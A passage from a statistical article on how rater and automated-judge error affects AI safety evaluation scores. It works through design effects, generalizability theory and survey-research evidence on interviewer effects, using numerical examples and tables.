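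Once the testers have hired the team, its strictness is a bias in that test. It counts as variance only if we imagine repeating the test with new raters. Treating it as variance is usually right, because a violation rate is meant to describe the model, not the opinions of 20 particular people. This is less obvious for automated judges, which testers pick deliberately. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, computes intervals that allow for a change of judge, and acknowledges that they are too wide for anyone interested only in the panel used.

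### The design effect

Count each flag as 1 and every other label as 0, and let σ² be the variance of a single label. The intra-rater correlation, ρ, is the share of that variance that comes from differences between raters. If testers assign items to raters at random, labels from different raters are uncorrelated, while any two labels from the same rater have a covariance of ρσ². A rater who labels m items contributes m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, so the variance of that rater's total is

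mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Adding the totals of k raters and dividing by n², where n = km is the number of items, gives

Var(score) = (σ²/n)·[1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The first factor is the variance of n independent labels. The factor in square brackets is the design effect. Survey statisticians use the same formula for interviewers, who can influence the answers of everyone they interview. *The anchoring method*, a paper on interviewer effects published by Statistics Canada, credits the formula to Leslie Kish (1965). The University of Michigan's *Appendix A (Interviewer Design Effect)* divides the number of interviews by the design effect to get the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would be equally informative.

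In the example, σ² is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09. The raters' personal flag rates have a standard deviation of 4.2 points and a variance of 0.0018, so ρ is 0.02. The table shows what happens when the same 20 raters label more items.

| Items | Workload per rater | Design effect | Effective sample size | Standard error if labels were independent (points) | Actual standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
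| 200 | 10 | 1.18 | 169 | 2.12 | 2.30 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 2.98 | 671 | 0.67 | 1.16 |
| 20,000 | 1,000 | 20.98 | 953 | 0.21 | 0.97 |
| 200,000 | 10,000 | 200.98 | 995 | 0.07 | 0.95 |

With only 20 raters, the effective sample size cannot exceed 1,000 however many items are added, because each rater's labels are equivalent to at most 1/ρ = 50 independent labels. The ordinary error bar still shrinks with every added item. At 20,000 items, it gives a 95% interval of about ±0.4 points, but the correct interval is about ±1.9 points. Messing's simulations show the same pattern, with ordinary intervals missing the true value more often as the number of items grows.

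The extra variance from shared habits exceeds the variance of independent labels when (m − 1)ρ is greater than 1, or when each rater labels more than 1 + 1/ρ items. Here the threshold is 51 labels per rater, or 1,020 items in all. With ρ = 0.03, which *The anchoring method* treats as typical for interviewers, 35 interviews per interviewer are enough to double the variance.

Testers can also rearrange the formula to find how many items they need for a given precision. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) does this for people's preferences between model answers, using the deliberately cautious assumption that all the judgements form one correlated group. To match n₀ independent judgements, the group must contain n₀(1 − ρ)/(1 − n₀ρ) judgements, which grows without limit as n₀ approaches 1/ρ. Applying the formula to each of the 20 raters gives a total of 980 items for an effective sample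 size of 500, 8,820 for 900 and about 97,000 for 990.

Hiring more raters avoids this limit. Doubling the test from 20,000 to 40,000 items with the same team raises the effective sample size from 953 to 976. If the test stays at 20,000 items and the team doubles to 40 raters, the effective sample size rises to about 1,820.

These figures assume equal workloads. If workloads are unequal, m in the formula must be the sum of the squared workloads divided by n, which is larger than the average. Suppose two of the 20 raters label 700 items each and the other 18 share the remaining 600. The average workload is still 100, but m is now 500. The design effect rises from 2.98 to 10.98, and the 2,000 labels are equivalent to only 182 independent labels.

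A value of ρ from one task may not suit another. Schnell and Kreuter point out in *Separating Interviewer and Sampling-Point Effects* that survey researchers have to calculate design effects question by question. For violation rates, ρ also depends on how common flags are, so a small ρ is weak reassurance when violations are rare. Suppose strict and lenient raters still flag 42% more and 42% less than average, but the average is 2.88% instead of 10%. Then ρ falls to about 0.005 and the limit on the effective sample size rises to about 3,700, but the standard error from the choice of 20 raters is still 9.5% of the score.

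### Separate terms for items and raters

The design effect combines everything into one correction. To decide whether to pay for more items or more raters, testers need to know how much variance comes from each. They can find out with a crossed design, in which every rater labels every item. Its score has the variance

Var(score) = V(item)/nᵢ + V(rater)/nᵣ + V(item × rater)/(nᵢnᵣ)

where nᵢ is the number of items and nᵣ the number of raters. V(item) measures how much answers differ in their tendency to attract flags, and more items reduce its contribution. V(rater) measures differences in overall strictness, and only more raters reduce its contribution. The last term covers a rater's particular reactions to particular items, together with momentary slips. Either more items or more raters will reduce it.

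The next table continues the example, assuming that differences between items account for 60% of a label's variance, differences between raters for 2%, and the rest for 38%. When each item has only one label, the last term is divided by the number of items. The three middle columns are in squared percentage points, so they add up to the square of the standard error.

| Design | Labels | Items | Raters | Item × rater | Standard error (points) |
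|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 raters share 2,000 items | 2,000 | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.17 | 1.16 |
| 20 raters share 20,000 items | 20,000 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.97 |
| 100 raters share 2,000 items | 2,000 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.79 |
| 3 raters each label all 2,000 items | 6,000 | 0.27 | 6.00 | 0.06 | 2.52 |
| 20 raters each label all 2,000 items | 40,000 | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 1.09 |

The cheapest way to reduce the standard error is to spread the same 2,000 labels over 100 people. If three people each label every item, labelling costs three times as much as dividing the items among 20 people, and the standard error more than doubles because the score depends on the habits of only three people. Having all 20 people label every item takes 40,000 labels and barely reduces the standard error compared with dividing the items among them. This crossed design is useful mainly for measuring the variance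 components, and a modest set of items is enough for that.

Generalizability theory is the standard method for this kind of analysis. Cronbach and colleagues set it out in 1972 for educational tests, where a pupil's mark depends on the tasks chosen and the examiners who grade them. Brennan (2025) describes it in *Generalizability Theory* as a framework that lets an investigator "disentangle multiple sources of error". A generalizability study (G-study) first collects data in which several sources of error vary and estimates a variance for each. A decision study (D-study) then divides those variances by the numbers of items and raters in a proposed design to predict its error.

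NCME's *Introduction to Generalizability Theory* (2025), from an American association for educational measurement, works through an example with three tasks and two raters. Real differences between the people tested have a variance of 0.25. The errors that affect comparisons between people have a variance of 0.09, of which 0.05 comes from people doing unusually well or badly on particular tasks and 0.02 from raters favouring particular people. The generalizability coefficient, the share of variance that reflects real differences, is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.09) = 0.74. Multiplying the error terms back up by the numbers of tasks and raters lets us predict the coefficient for other designs. Ten tasks with two raters would give about 0.86, and three tasks with ten raters about 0.81, even though the second design requires 30 scores per person instead of 20. The theory does not assume that raters are the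 main source of error, and in this example adding tasks raises the coefficient more than adding raters does.

Similarly, the European Social Survey plans its sample sizes using design effects predicted from earlier rounds, according to *Considering interviewer and design effects when planning sample sizes*.

### Comparing models with a single judge

The error that matters also depends on the use of the score. Stanford AIMS Lab notes that a rater who is generous to everyone changes the level of the scores but not the ranking. If the same raters label every model's answers to the same prompts, both the raters' general strictness and the general difficulty of the prompts drop out of the comparison. What remains is

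V(model × item)/nᵢ + V(model × rater)/nᵣ + V(model × item × rater)/(nᵢnᵣ)

The middle term arises when raters are unusually strict or lenient towards a particular model, perhaps because they like its style. In the NCME example, the error variance is 0.12 for absolute scores and 0.09 for comparisons. A safety grade with a fixed limit depends on the absolute score, so a rater's overall strictness affects the grade even if it doesn't affect a ranking. Strictness also affects the ranking if different teams label different models.

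With a single automated judge, nᵣ is 1, and the model-by-judge term keeps its full size however long the test is. The generalizability coefficient then has a ceiling of

V(model)/[V(model) + V(model × judge)]

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured this ceiling for chat benchmarks, which score the quality of answers rather than their safety. Nine automated judges each scored every answer three times on a scale from 0 to 5. The answers came from 42 systems (14 models with three prompt configurations each), and the questions came from three public benchmarks and a set that Anand had selected because it separated models well. With a single judge, the ceiling ranged from 0.60 on MT-Bench to 0.79 on Arena-Hard, below the conventional standard of 0.80. On a third benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, one judge needed 153 items to match two judges with 30.

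The height of the ceiling depends heavily on which judges are included. Anand's nine judges included a deliberately weak model and an outdated one. With only the six current judges, the ceiling on MT-Bench rose to 0.798, and the other three ceilings were between 0.83 and 0.93. These figures are the better guide to current practice. They weaken the case that a single judge is generally inadequate, but adding items still cannot raise the ceiling.

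Changing the judge's task can raise the ceiling. When Anand's judges chose the better of two answers instead of scoring each alone, the ceiling was 0.986 and one judge was enough. But the judges favoured the answer they saw first. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second, so testers have to present each pair in both orders. The model-by-judge term does not include a preference that all judges share.

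Asking one judge the same question repeatedly helps very little. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies the design-effect formula to ten ratings of the same item by the same model. Across 21 combinations of model and prompt, the correlation between ratings ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.1 and 1.8 independent ones. This correlation is much higher than in the 20-rater example because it is between repeated ratings of one item, so the two are not directly comparable.

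### Three meanings of growth with scale

People who say that rater error grows with scale may mean that its share of the total error grows, that the design effect grows, or that raters make more mistakes. Only the last involves a change in the raters' work.

Adding items reduces sampling error but not the error from differences between raters, so those differences account for a growing share of the score's variance. In the 20-rater example, they contribute 0.95 points to the standard error at every test size, but their share of the variance rises from 17% at 200 items to 67% at 2,000 and 95% at 20,000. A fixed bias also stays the same size as items are added, so its share of the total error grows too.

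Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, give an extreme case. A survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated the share of American adults with a first COVID-19 vaccination by 17 percentage points in May 2021. A panel of about 1,000 people was off by 4.2 points. Bradley and colleagues calculate that in April the large survey was no more accurate than a random sample of ten people. They trace much of the error to who answered, so the case illustrates that a large sample does not remove bias, but it is not evidence about raters.

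Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who designed the survey, had objected to an earlier version of this analysis in *Big data, big problems*. They argued that the analysis left no room for measurement error, such as wrong answers from respondents, and judged the survey only as an estimate of a national average. The survey was meant to detect changes and compare places, which it could do if its bias stayed roughly constant. They calculated that a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to match the survey's ranking of the states by vaccination rate in late March. A developer who uses the same raters to compare versions of a model can defend a biased score in a similar way.

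The design effect grows with each rater's workload, which need not grow with the test. If testers hire 200 raters instead of 20 for 20,000 items, each rater still labels 100 items and the design effect stays at 2.98. The labels then carry as much information as about 6,700 independent labels, instead of 953. When a single automated judge labels the whole test, its workload equals the number of items, so it always grows with the test.

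Whether raters make more mistakes in a larger operation is an empirical question, but survey statisticians have long suspected that they do. David (1978), in *Non-Sampling Errors in Agricultural Surveys*, wrote that sample size has no effect on non-sampling error in theory, but that a bigger sample usually brings "looser supervision, a bigger field staff and more data to process". Banda (2003), in *Nonsampling errors in surveys*, a draft chapter for a United Nations handbook, warns that this error may increase with sample size, and lists untrained interviewers and poor supervision among its causes. According to the University of Michigan's guidance, adding interviewers, the usual remedy for a high design effect, may increase the variance between them if paying for them means cutting training or supervision.

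A technical document from the American Statistical Association argues that, in a census, carefully counting a sample of the people still uncounted may be more accurate than a standard attempt to reach them all, because it can reduce measurement error by more than it adds sampling error. The document treats the choice as one to make case by case, based on each method's accuracy and cost.

These judgements about what may happen do not measure the effect of size. Some of David's data come closer. The Philippine Bureau of Agricultural Economics interviewed every village captain in the country about local farming. In the Ilocos region, the captains overstated the area under rice and corn by more than 100% in all but one province, compared with household listings from a sample of villages. Complete coverage did not ensure accuracy. But the captains were reporting on other people's farms, so the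 comparison cannot separate the effect of the operation's size from the effect of using poorly informed sources. A proper test would run the same labelling task at two sizes and check a random sample of labels from each.

Even a small effect would matter. In the example, moving from 20 raters and 2,000 items to 200 raters and 20,000 items cuts the standard error from 1.16 points to 0.37. If the original labels were unbiased, hurried training would cancel this entire gain if it raised the average flag rate by 1.1 points. That is about one extra false alarm in every 80 acceptable answers.

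### What data are needed to estimate ρ

Testers can estimate ρ only if their records show who gave each label. The calculation is simple when items are assigned to raters at random and each item gets one label. If the 20 raters in the example each labelled 100 items and all had the same standards, chance alone would give their flag rates a standard deviation of about 3.0 percentage points. With the example's strict and lenient raters, the standard deviation would be about 5.2 points. The excess variance comes from differences between raters, and dividing it by the total variance of a label gives ρ. The estimate can be negative by chance, in which case survey researchers usually treat it as zero.

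If raters have equal workloads, testers can treat each rater's flag rate as a single observation and get the correct standard error without estimating ρ. Here it is 5.2/√20, or 1.16 points.

Rater identifiers are not enough if raters are assigned different kinds of answers. Suppose one rater labels only answers about violent crime, of which 12% break the policy, and another labels only legal advice, of which 4% do. Their flag rates will differ by eight percentage points even if neither makes a mistake, and the calculation will attribute the gap to the raters. Conversely, a strict rater who gets the mildest answers can seem average.

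*The anchoring method* describes the same problem in surveys. Daytime interviewers reach more people who are out of work, and managers often send experienced interviewers to difficult respondents. Either practice can create a spurious correlation among one interviewer's results. Where each interviewer works in only one area, the effects of interviewer and area are completely confounded. Analysts can still compute a valid overall standard error by treating each area as a unit, but they cannot tell how much of that error comes from the interviewers. The remedy is an interpenetrated design, which assigns cases to interviewers at random. This is expensive when interviewers have to travel, so some field surveys randomise only part of the workload. Sending items to raters in random order adds no travel costs.

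A crossed design solves the assignment problem in another way, by having every rater see the same items. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) fits two models to such data. The first has a term only for the dialogue, so differences between annotators are left in the unexplained variation. The second adds a term for each annotator, which separates their habitual use of the scale from other noise.

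To separate a rater's lasting reaction to an item from a momentary slip, testers also need the same rater to label the same item more than once. This is easy with automated judges, but the service that ran Anand's judges stored earlier responses, and at first 99.8% of the repeats were exact copies. If he had not noticed, the judges would have seemed perfectly consistent.

With few raters, even good data give only a rough estimate of ρ. If raters' habits follow a normal distribution and each rater labels many items, a 95% interval for the variance between 20 raters runs from about 0.6 to 2.1 times the estimate. If the estimated ρ is 0.02, the true value could then be anywhere from about 0.012 to 0.043, and the limit on the team's effective sample size could be from about 470 to 1,700. With three raters or judges, the interval for the variance runs from about a quarter of the estimate to 40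 times it. Adding more items cannot narrow these intervals, because it adds no new raters.

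## What surveys found when they measured interviewer error

Survey statisticians have measured ρ, the correlation between results from the same interviewer, since the mid-twentieth century. Their figures give a first idea of how large such correlations are and which tasks raise them. Interviewers are an imperfect parallel for raters, because an interviewer can influence an answer as well as record it.

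### Random assignment and repeated interviews

The Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis developed interpenetrated assignment for crop surveys in Bengal in the 1930s and 1940s. He randomly divided a sample into subsamples and sent a different team to each, so any difference between teams beyond sampling error must come from their work. Schnell and Kreuter describe the simplest face-to-face version, in which researchers randomly divide the addresses in each small area among several interviewers, who work independently.

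Suppose two interviewers each visit 200 randomly assigned adults in one town, and one reports 4% unemployment while the other reports 10%. The difference has a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points from sampling alone, so a gap this large would arise by chance only about once in 50 times. The comparison does not show which interviewer is right, and it cannot detect a mistake that both make. If the questionnaire leads every interviewer to count students as unemployed, their figures will agree but will all be too high.

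In a reinterview, the same people answer the same questions a second time. The share of people whose two answers differ is the gross difference rate, g. *Simple Response Variance* (Biemer, 2004) explains that Hansen, Hurwitz and Pritzker interpreted this rate in 1964 by comparing each answer to the toss of a coin that comes up "yes" with probability Pᵢ for person i. The variance of one toss is Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ), and its average over the population is the simple response variance. If the two interviews are independent and take place under the same conditions, g/2 estimates the simple response variance.

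The index of inconsistency is the simple response variance divided by the total variance of a single answer, and it runs from zero to one. Its usual estimate equals 1 − κ, where κ is Cohen's kappa. If two rounds of labels have a kappa of 0.6, then under the same assumptions 40% of the variance of a single label is noise.

This method can miss errors that a rater repeats in both rounds. The rater from the earlier example has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98. At a true violation rate of 1%, two independent rounds of that rater's labels would differ on 4.1% of the answers, and the index would be 0.73. If the rater made exactly the same mistakes in both rounds, g and the index would both be zero, but the measured violation rate would still be 2.88%. If the errors in the two rounds had a correlation of 0.5, the method would find only half of the simple response variance.

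Biemer notes that these assumptions seldom hold. People remember their first answers, or misread a question the same way twice. The survey organisation may also send more experienced interviewers the second time. If the original interviews have an index of 0.40 and the reinterviews 0.20, the comparison gives about 0.30, which makes the original survey look more reliable than it was.

Biemer also describes a way to estimate error rates when the two rounds differ in quality. Two labels per item are normally too few for this, but Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that they are enough if the items fall into two groups with different true rates and the same error rates. Each group gives three independent frequencies, and the six together are enough to estimate the two true rates and each round's sensitivity and specificity. A safety team could try this with direct requests as one group and requests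 that use a pretext as the other. It would have to assume that errors in the two rounds are independent and that raters judge both kinds of request equally well. The second assumption seems unlikely to hold.

Estimating bias requires a second measurement that is more accurate than the first. After the 1950 census, the US Census Bureau ran a Post-Enumeration Survey with intensive reinterviews. In *The 1950 Census and the Post-Enumeration Survey*, Pritzker and Sands distinguish the accuracy of a datum (one person's recorded response) from that of a statistic (a result computed from many responses). This matters because opposite mistakes cancel in a total. Falorsi, Pallara and Russo (2003) describe reconciliation, used in some surveys, in which the interviewer asks the respondent which of two conflicting answers is correct. The verified set in a safety evaluation is also meant to provide a more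 accurate measurement for estimating bias.

| Design | What it estimates | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Interpenetrated assignment | Variance between interviewers | Mistakes that all interviewers share |
| Reinterview under the same conditions | Simple response variance | Mistakes that recur in both interviews |
| Better or reconciled reinterview | Bias relative to the improved answers | Mistakes that survive the improvement |

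### The Census Bureau's model of response error

In 1961 Morris Hansen, William Hurwitz and Max Bershad of the Census Bureau put these kinds of error into one model. They imagined repeating a survey many times under the same general conditions. Each recorded answer is the person's average answer over all the repetitions plus a response deviation, which changes from one repetition to the next. For a rate based on n people, with m people per interviewer, the mean squared error is

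MSE = SV/n + (SRV/n)·[1 + (m − 1)ρ_d] + B²

SV is the variance between people's average answers, SRV is the simple response variance and B is the bias. ρ_d is the correlation between the response deviations of two people who have the same interviewer. This version assumes a large population and no relation between the sampling errors and the response deviations, while the full model adds a term for that relation.

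The square brackets contain the design effect again, but here it multiplies only the response variance. The earlier ρ, the interviewer's share of the total variance, equals ρ_d multiplied by the index of inconsistency. In the example of 20 raters who each label 100 answers, the index is 0.4, meaning that 40% of the variance in labels comes from differences between judgements of the same item. Since ρ is 0.02, ρ_d is 0.05. Sampling contributes 0.27 squared percentage points to the variance of the score. Response error would contribute 0.18 if the deviations were independent, but the correlation raises this to 1.07, about four times the sampling contribution.

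A reinterview by a different interviewer estimates SRV, and interpenetrated assignment estimates ρ_d × SRV, but neither design estimates B. Sending the same interviewer back would hide part of both quantities, because that interviewer's habits would recur.

### The 1950 census experiment

The Bureau tested its enumerators, the people who went from house to house, during the 1950 census. Its procedural history of that census, quoted by the National Academies, describes ten experimental district offices in Ohio and Michigan. In four, the Bureau assigned work so that it could study differences between enumerators. In the other six, it tried alternative procedures, including self-enumeration, in which people fill in the census form themselves.

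Schnell and Kreuter, drawing on Leslie Kish's 1962 review, report that enumerators influenced the answers to difficult factual questions, which required people to search their memories or make calculations about the past.

A full count has no sampling variance, so it is more useful to compare the variance between enumerators with the sampling variance of a large sample. The Census Bureau's *Accuracy of census statistics with and without sampling* (1960) examined how questioning 25% of households instead of all of them affects accuracy. The model shows why the loss of accuracy could be small. Suppose each enumerator covers 500 people and ρ is 0.01. In a full count of N people, differences between enumerators add about 500 × 0.01 = 5 units of variance, where a unit is σ²/N and σ² is the variance of one answer. Questioning a random quarter of the people, with the same enumerators, adds three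 units of sampling variance to those five.

Cutting the interviews by three quarters therefore raises the total variance from five units to eight, and the standard error by 26%. If ρ were only 0.006, the enumerators would add as much variance to the full count as sampling adds to the quarter sample. These figures are invented and leave out one-off slips and bias, but the comparison is the same for a village as for a state if the enumerators' workloads are the same.

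Bureau statisticians had already concluded in *Measuring the Accuracy of Enumerative Surveys* (1951) that a relatively small survey with careful training and follow-up can give the most accurate figure for some items. In the example above, halving ρ to 0.005 would reduce the quarter sample's variance from 8 units to 5.5, close to the original full count's 5.

The next census, in 1960, moved to self-enumeration. The Bureau mailed each householder a form to complete, according to IPUMS's *1960 Census*, a guide to the census documents. Enumerators then collected the forms and copied the answers onto sheets for the computer. They still interviewed households that had left the form blank or filled it in wrongly, so the change reduced their influence but did not remove it. A badly worded question could still mislead everyone who read it.

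The Bureau had already tested self-enumeration in 1948 and was trying it in other districts in 1950, so the idea did not come from the 1950 experiment. The evidence of enumerator variance more plausibly strengthened an existing case. The same people worked on enumerator variance and self-enumeration. The National Academy of Sciences' *Morris Howard Hansen* (1996), a biographical memoir, credits Hansen with work on models of non-sampling error and with pressing the Bureau to adopt self-enumeration and mail.

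### Typical correlations and workloads

Most published values of ρ are small. *The Past, Present, and Future of Research on Interviewer Effects* (Olson, Smyth and colleagues, 2020) gives a range from 0.001 to 0.20, with some higher values and medians typically below 0.02. For telephone surveys, Schnell and Kreuter give an average of 0.01 and cite Robert Groves's observation that values above 0.1 are rare. Telephone interviewers often complete 60 to 70 interviews each. The table applies the design-effect formula to values from these reviews.

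| Correlation | ρ | Interviews per interviewer | Design effect | Increase in standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of the range | 0.001 | 50 | 1.05 | 2% |
| Telephone average | 0.01 | 70 | 1.69 | 30% |
| Upper limit of typical medians | 0.02 | 50 | 1.98 | 41% |
| Rarely exceeded by telephone | 0.10 | 50 | 5.90 | 143% |
| High end of the range | 0.20 | 50 | 10.80 | 229% |

Interviewers add more variance than sampling does when the design effect is above 2. Interviewer variance was smaller than sampling variance for the average telephone question, about equal to it at a ρ of 0.02, and almost ten times as large at the high end of the range. The average telephone survey stays below a design effect of 2 partly because its interviewers have modest workloads.

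Individual estimates of ρ are unreliable. In *Measuring and Explaining Interviewer Effects in Centralized Telephone Surveys* (1986), Groves and Magilavy analysed nine surveys conducted over six years, most with 30 to 40 interviewers. They found that estimates based on so few interviewers were unstable, and they thought this called earlier conclusions into question. If the true ρ is 0.01 and 35 interviewers complete 65 interviews each, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.006, so an estimate near zero or near 0.02 would not be unusual. Groves and Magilavy therefore pooled estimates across questions and surveys, and the pooled correlations were somewhat smaller than those published earlier.

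The evidence on whether the type of question predicts ρ is inconsistent. Schnell and Kreuter cite several studies in which questions about attitudes had larger interviewer effects than questions about facts. They also cite three that did not replicate this, including studies by Kish and by Groves and Magilavy. Open questions, which offer no list of answers, had larger effects in two British studies but not in two later American ones. In the US National Crime Survey, emotional topics such as criminal victimisation had larger effects than income or education.

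The difficulty of a question is a somewhat better guide to the size of interviewer effects. Besides the 1950 census result, studies have found large effects when people list the members of their social networks or rate political parties. One study by Mangione and colleagues found no link between difficulty and interviewer effects. Schnell and Kreuter suggest that interviewers matter most when the topic is unfamiliar or the respondent has no settled answer, because the respondent then looks to the interviewer for help. This applies to difficult factual questions as well as attitudes, which accounts for some of the conflicting results. If the same holds for safety labels, raters would differ little on plain refusals and more where the policy leaves room for interpretation, though raters have only the guidelines to turn to, not an interviewer.

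### Interviewers compared with neighbourhoods

Most face-to-face surveys send one interviewer to each neighbourhood, so the interviewer's influence on the answers can't be separated from the neighbourhood's. Schnell and Kreuter separated the two in a German survey on fear of crime.

The research team visited 160 randomly selected election districts and noted the address of every third household along a route. They then divided the addresses at random among several surveys that used the same questionnaire. Two different companies conducted two of these surveys face to face, and each normally sent one interviewer to a district, so two interviewers working independently questioned comparable samples of neighbours. Differences between districts that appeared in both surveys suggested an effect of the neighbourhood, while differences between the two surveys within a district suggested an effect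 of the interviewers. The main analysis covered 118 questions and 2,280 respondents, questioned by 264 interviewers in 132 districts.

Interviewer and neighbourhood effects together raised standard errors by 39% on average. Interviewers accounted for an average of 77% of the variance from these two sources, with a median of 82%. With eight or nine interviews per interviewer, these averages imply a combined correlation of roughly 0.12, of which about 0.09 came from interviewers. The interviewer figure is several times the typical one for telephone surveys, even though these interviewers had far smaller workloads.

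The interviewers' share of the combined variance varied greatly between questions. It was only about 13% for home ownership, which depended heavily on the neighbourhood, and between 49% and 58% for questions about graffiti, abandoned houses and similar signs of disorder. It was 67% for the distance to the nearest railway station, although anyone could check that on a map. Schnell and Kreuter had classified this question as difficult, and it offered no list of answers, so people may have needed help with their estimates.

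For a question with average values, interviewers added about 0.7 times the variance of a simple random sample, so sampling error was still larger. Interviewer error was larger for the questions about disorder and the railway station. The standard errors for these questions were more than twice those of a simple random sample, so the combined sources added more than three times its variance. Interviewers alone therefore added about one and a half times the sampling variance for disorder and about twice for the station.

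The 77% may include effects other than how interviewers ask questions. The two interviewers in each district worked for different companies, so the model counts any difference between the companies as interviewer variance. This effect is probably small, since the two surveys produced similar overall distributions of answers. Interviewers may also have persuaded different people to take part. Only about 40% of eligible households or respondents completed an interview, and *Explaining Interviewer Effects* (West and Blom, 2017) lists recruitment among the stages of a survey that interviewers influence. Labelling tasks have no equivalent of this recruitment effect, because raters receive a fixed set of answers.

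Schnell and Kreuter list six earlier studies that separated the effects of interviewers from those of areas. In all six, interviewers caused at least part of the similarity among answers from the same area, so the German result is unusual mainly in its size. It came from one country and one topic, fear of crime, where people have no ready answer to many of the questions.

### Training and supervision

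Survey organisations try to reduce ρ through standardised interviewing. They tell interviewers to read each question exactly as written, record the answer as given, and follow up an unclear answer without suggesting a better one. Schnell and Kreuter conclude from earlier studies that good training and a standard procedure reduce interviewer effects. These effects were strongest where interviewers could choose their own follow-up questions, code answers themselves or decide when to accept a neutral answer.

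Those comparisons show which behaviour goes with a high correlation, but not how much a particular course of training lowers it. Olson and colleagues report that few studies have tested training in how to ask questions. Many more have tested training in how to avoid refusals. Organisations often choose training methods with little or no evidence that they work, and some training materials do not adequately explain even how to read a question word for word.

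Successful training could make survey estimates considerably more precise. With 50 interviews per interviewer, reducing ρ from 0.02 to 0.01 would lower the design effect from 1.98 to 1.49, equivalent to increasing the sample by a third at the same workload. The benefit grows with the workload. With 1,000 interviews per interviewer, the same reduction would be nearly equivalent to doubling the sample.

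Training can lower ρ and still make the score less accurate. In the earlier example of 20 raters drawn from a pool of strict and lenient ones, the score on 2,000 items has a standard error of 1.16 percentage points. If the true violation rate is the pool's average of 10%, that is also the root mean squared error. If a trainer taught all the raters the strict reading, ρ would fall to zero, but they would flag 14.2% of the answers, and the root mean squared error would rise to about 4.3 points. The training would look successful under interpenetrated assignment because ρ fell. Comparison with a verified set would reveal the problem if its checkers had not learned the same reading.

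Some researchers would let interviewers explain what a question means instead of repeating its wording, an approach called conversational interviewing. *Can Conversational Interviewing Improve Survey Response Quality without Increasing Interviewer Effects?* (West, Conrad and colleagues, 2018) cites several studies in which this reduced bias in answers to complex questions, and describes the concern that it could also raise ρ. Even if it does, the approach can still be worthwhile. In a survey of 1,000 people by 20 interviewers, with a true rate near 50%, raising ρ from 0.01 to 0.03 would increase the standard error from 1.9 to 2.5 percentage points. Removing a bias of more than 1.6 points would make up for that increase.

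Supervisors can also cause correlated errors among the interviewers they oversee. For the 1960 census, the Bureau studied crew leaders as well as enumerators in *Effects of Interviews and Crew Leaders*. If a crew leader explains a question wrongly to 15 enumerators, comparing them with each other will not reveal the mistake, though comparing their crew with others can. To make the same check, a safety team would need to record which trainer or team leader instructed each rater.

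Survey organisations have combined several checks on interviewers for decades. The National Center for Health Statistics' *Quality Control and Measurement of Nonsampling Error in the Health Interview Survey* (1973) describes a programme that included interviewer training, field observation, reinterviews and a study of how interviewers differed. Supervisors can now also listen to recordings and examine how long each question took. Olson and colleagues describe one project that checked such statistical warning signs against the work of three interviewers known to have invented data, and found that the signs identified some problems but missed others. Olson and colleagues also report that interviewers speed up as they gain experience, so checks made only at the start of fieldwork may not describe later interviews.

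## How rater pools differ from interviewer teams

An interviewer asks a question and records another person's answer, whereas a rater records their own judgement of whether a model's answer breaks the policy. A rater is partly an interviewer, partly a respondent and partly a coder (the clerk who sorts written survey answers into categories). Some survey findings about interviewers apply directly to raters, but others depend on a conversation that labelling does not involve.

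### What carries over from surveys

The design-effect formula applies to raters as well as interviewers, because it requires only that results from the same person are alike, whatever the reason. Typical values of ρ from surveys are less useful for raters. Their ρ could be larger because a rater's opinion goes directly into the label, while an interviewer influences an answer indirectly, through tone, explanations or follow-up questions, and the respondent still supplies most of it. But it could also be smaller, because all raters work from the same written policy and cannot influence the answer they are judging.

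The two jobs also differ in what the true value describes. In a survey, it describes the person who answers, as Chew and colleagues explain. If one respondent watches three hours of television a day and another watches none, their different answers are both correct. In labelling, the true value normally describes the item, so when two raters label the same item differently, one of them is wrong.

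Chew and colleagues also consider tasks in which each annotator may have a defensible reading. They analysed VariErr, whose four annotators labelled 500 sentence pairs and, two months later, judged the pooled labels, including their own. Their estimates imply that differences between annotators accounted for about 2% of the variance, on the scale of their logistic model, when an error was defined as a departure from the consensus, and about 30% when it was defined as a label that the annotator later rejected. Four annotators are too few to estimate either share precisely, but a team that reports ρ needs to say which kind of error it measured.

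Raters also behave like survey respondents. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, argue that research on how people answer survey questions can predict where labels go wrong. Respondents often skip the instructions or choose the first reasonable option. Some learn that a "yes" brings follow-up questions and start saying "no". A safety rater who must choose a hazard category and write a reason after every flag can likewise avoid extra work by marking answers as acceptable. Beck (2025), in *Improving Annotation Quality*, similarly found that annotators were less likely to correct a suggested value when they had to supply the right one. When such an incentive acts on all raters, it produces missed violations that comparing their labels cannot detect.

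Labellers answer much the same question repeatedly, and often continue until they choose to stop. Boredom and fatigue therefore have more time to build up than in a survey, which covers many different questions and then ends.

In *Position*, Eckman and colleagues also contrast surveys, which estimate a share of a population, with training labels, which help a model learn patterns. Safety evaluations are like surveys in this respect, because a violation rate is an estimated share. Survey standards therefore apply more directly to them than to training data, the focus of most research on labelling.

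### Matching survey errors to labelling errors

*Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026), a short course for survey researchers, matches the parts of total survey error to labelling as follows.

| Survey concept | Question in a survey | Question in labelling |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Is the answer correct and reliable? | Is the label correct? |
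| Validity | Does the question measure the intended concept? | Does the label reflect the concept? |
| Measurement error | How do interviewers affect answers? | How do annotators affect labels? |
| Representation | Who responds? | Who labels? |
| Coverage | Whom does the list of possible respondents miss? | Which annotators are missing? |
| Sampling | Which people does the survey select? | Which annotators does the project employ? |

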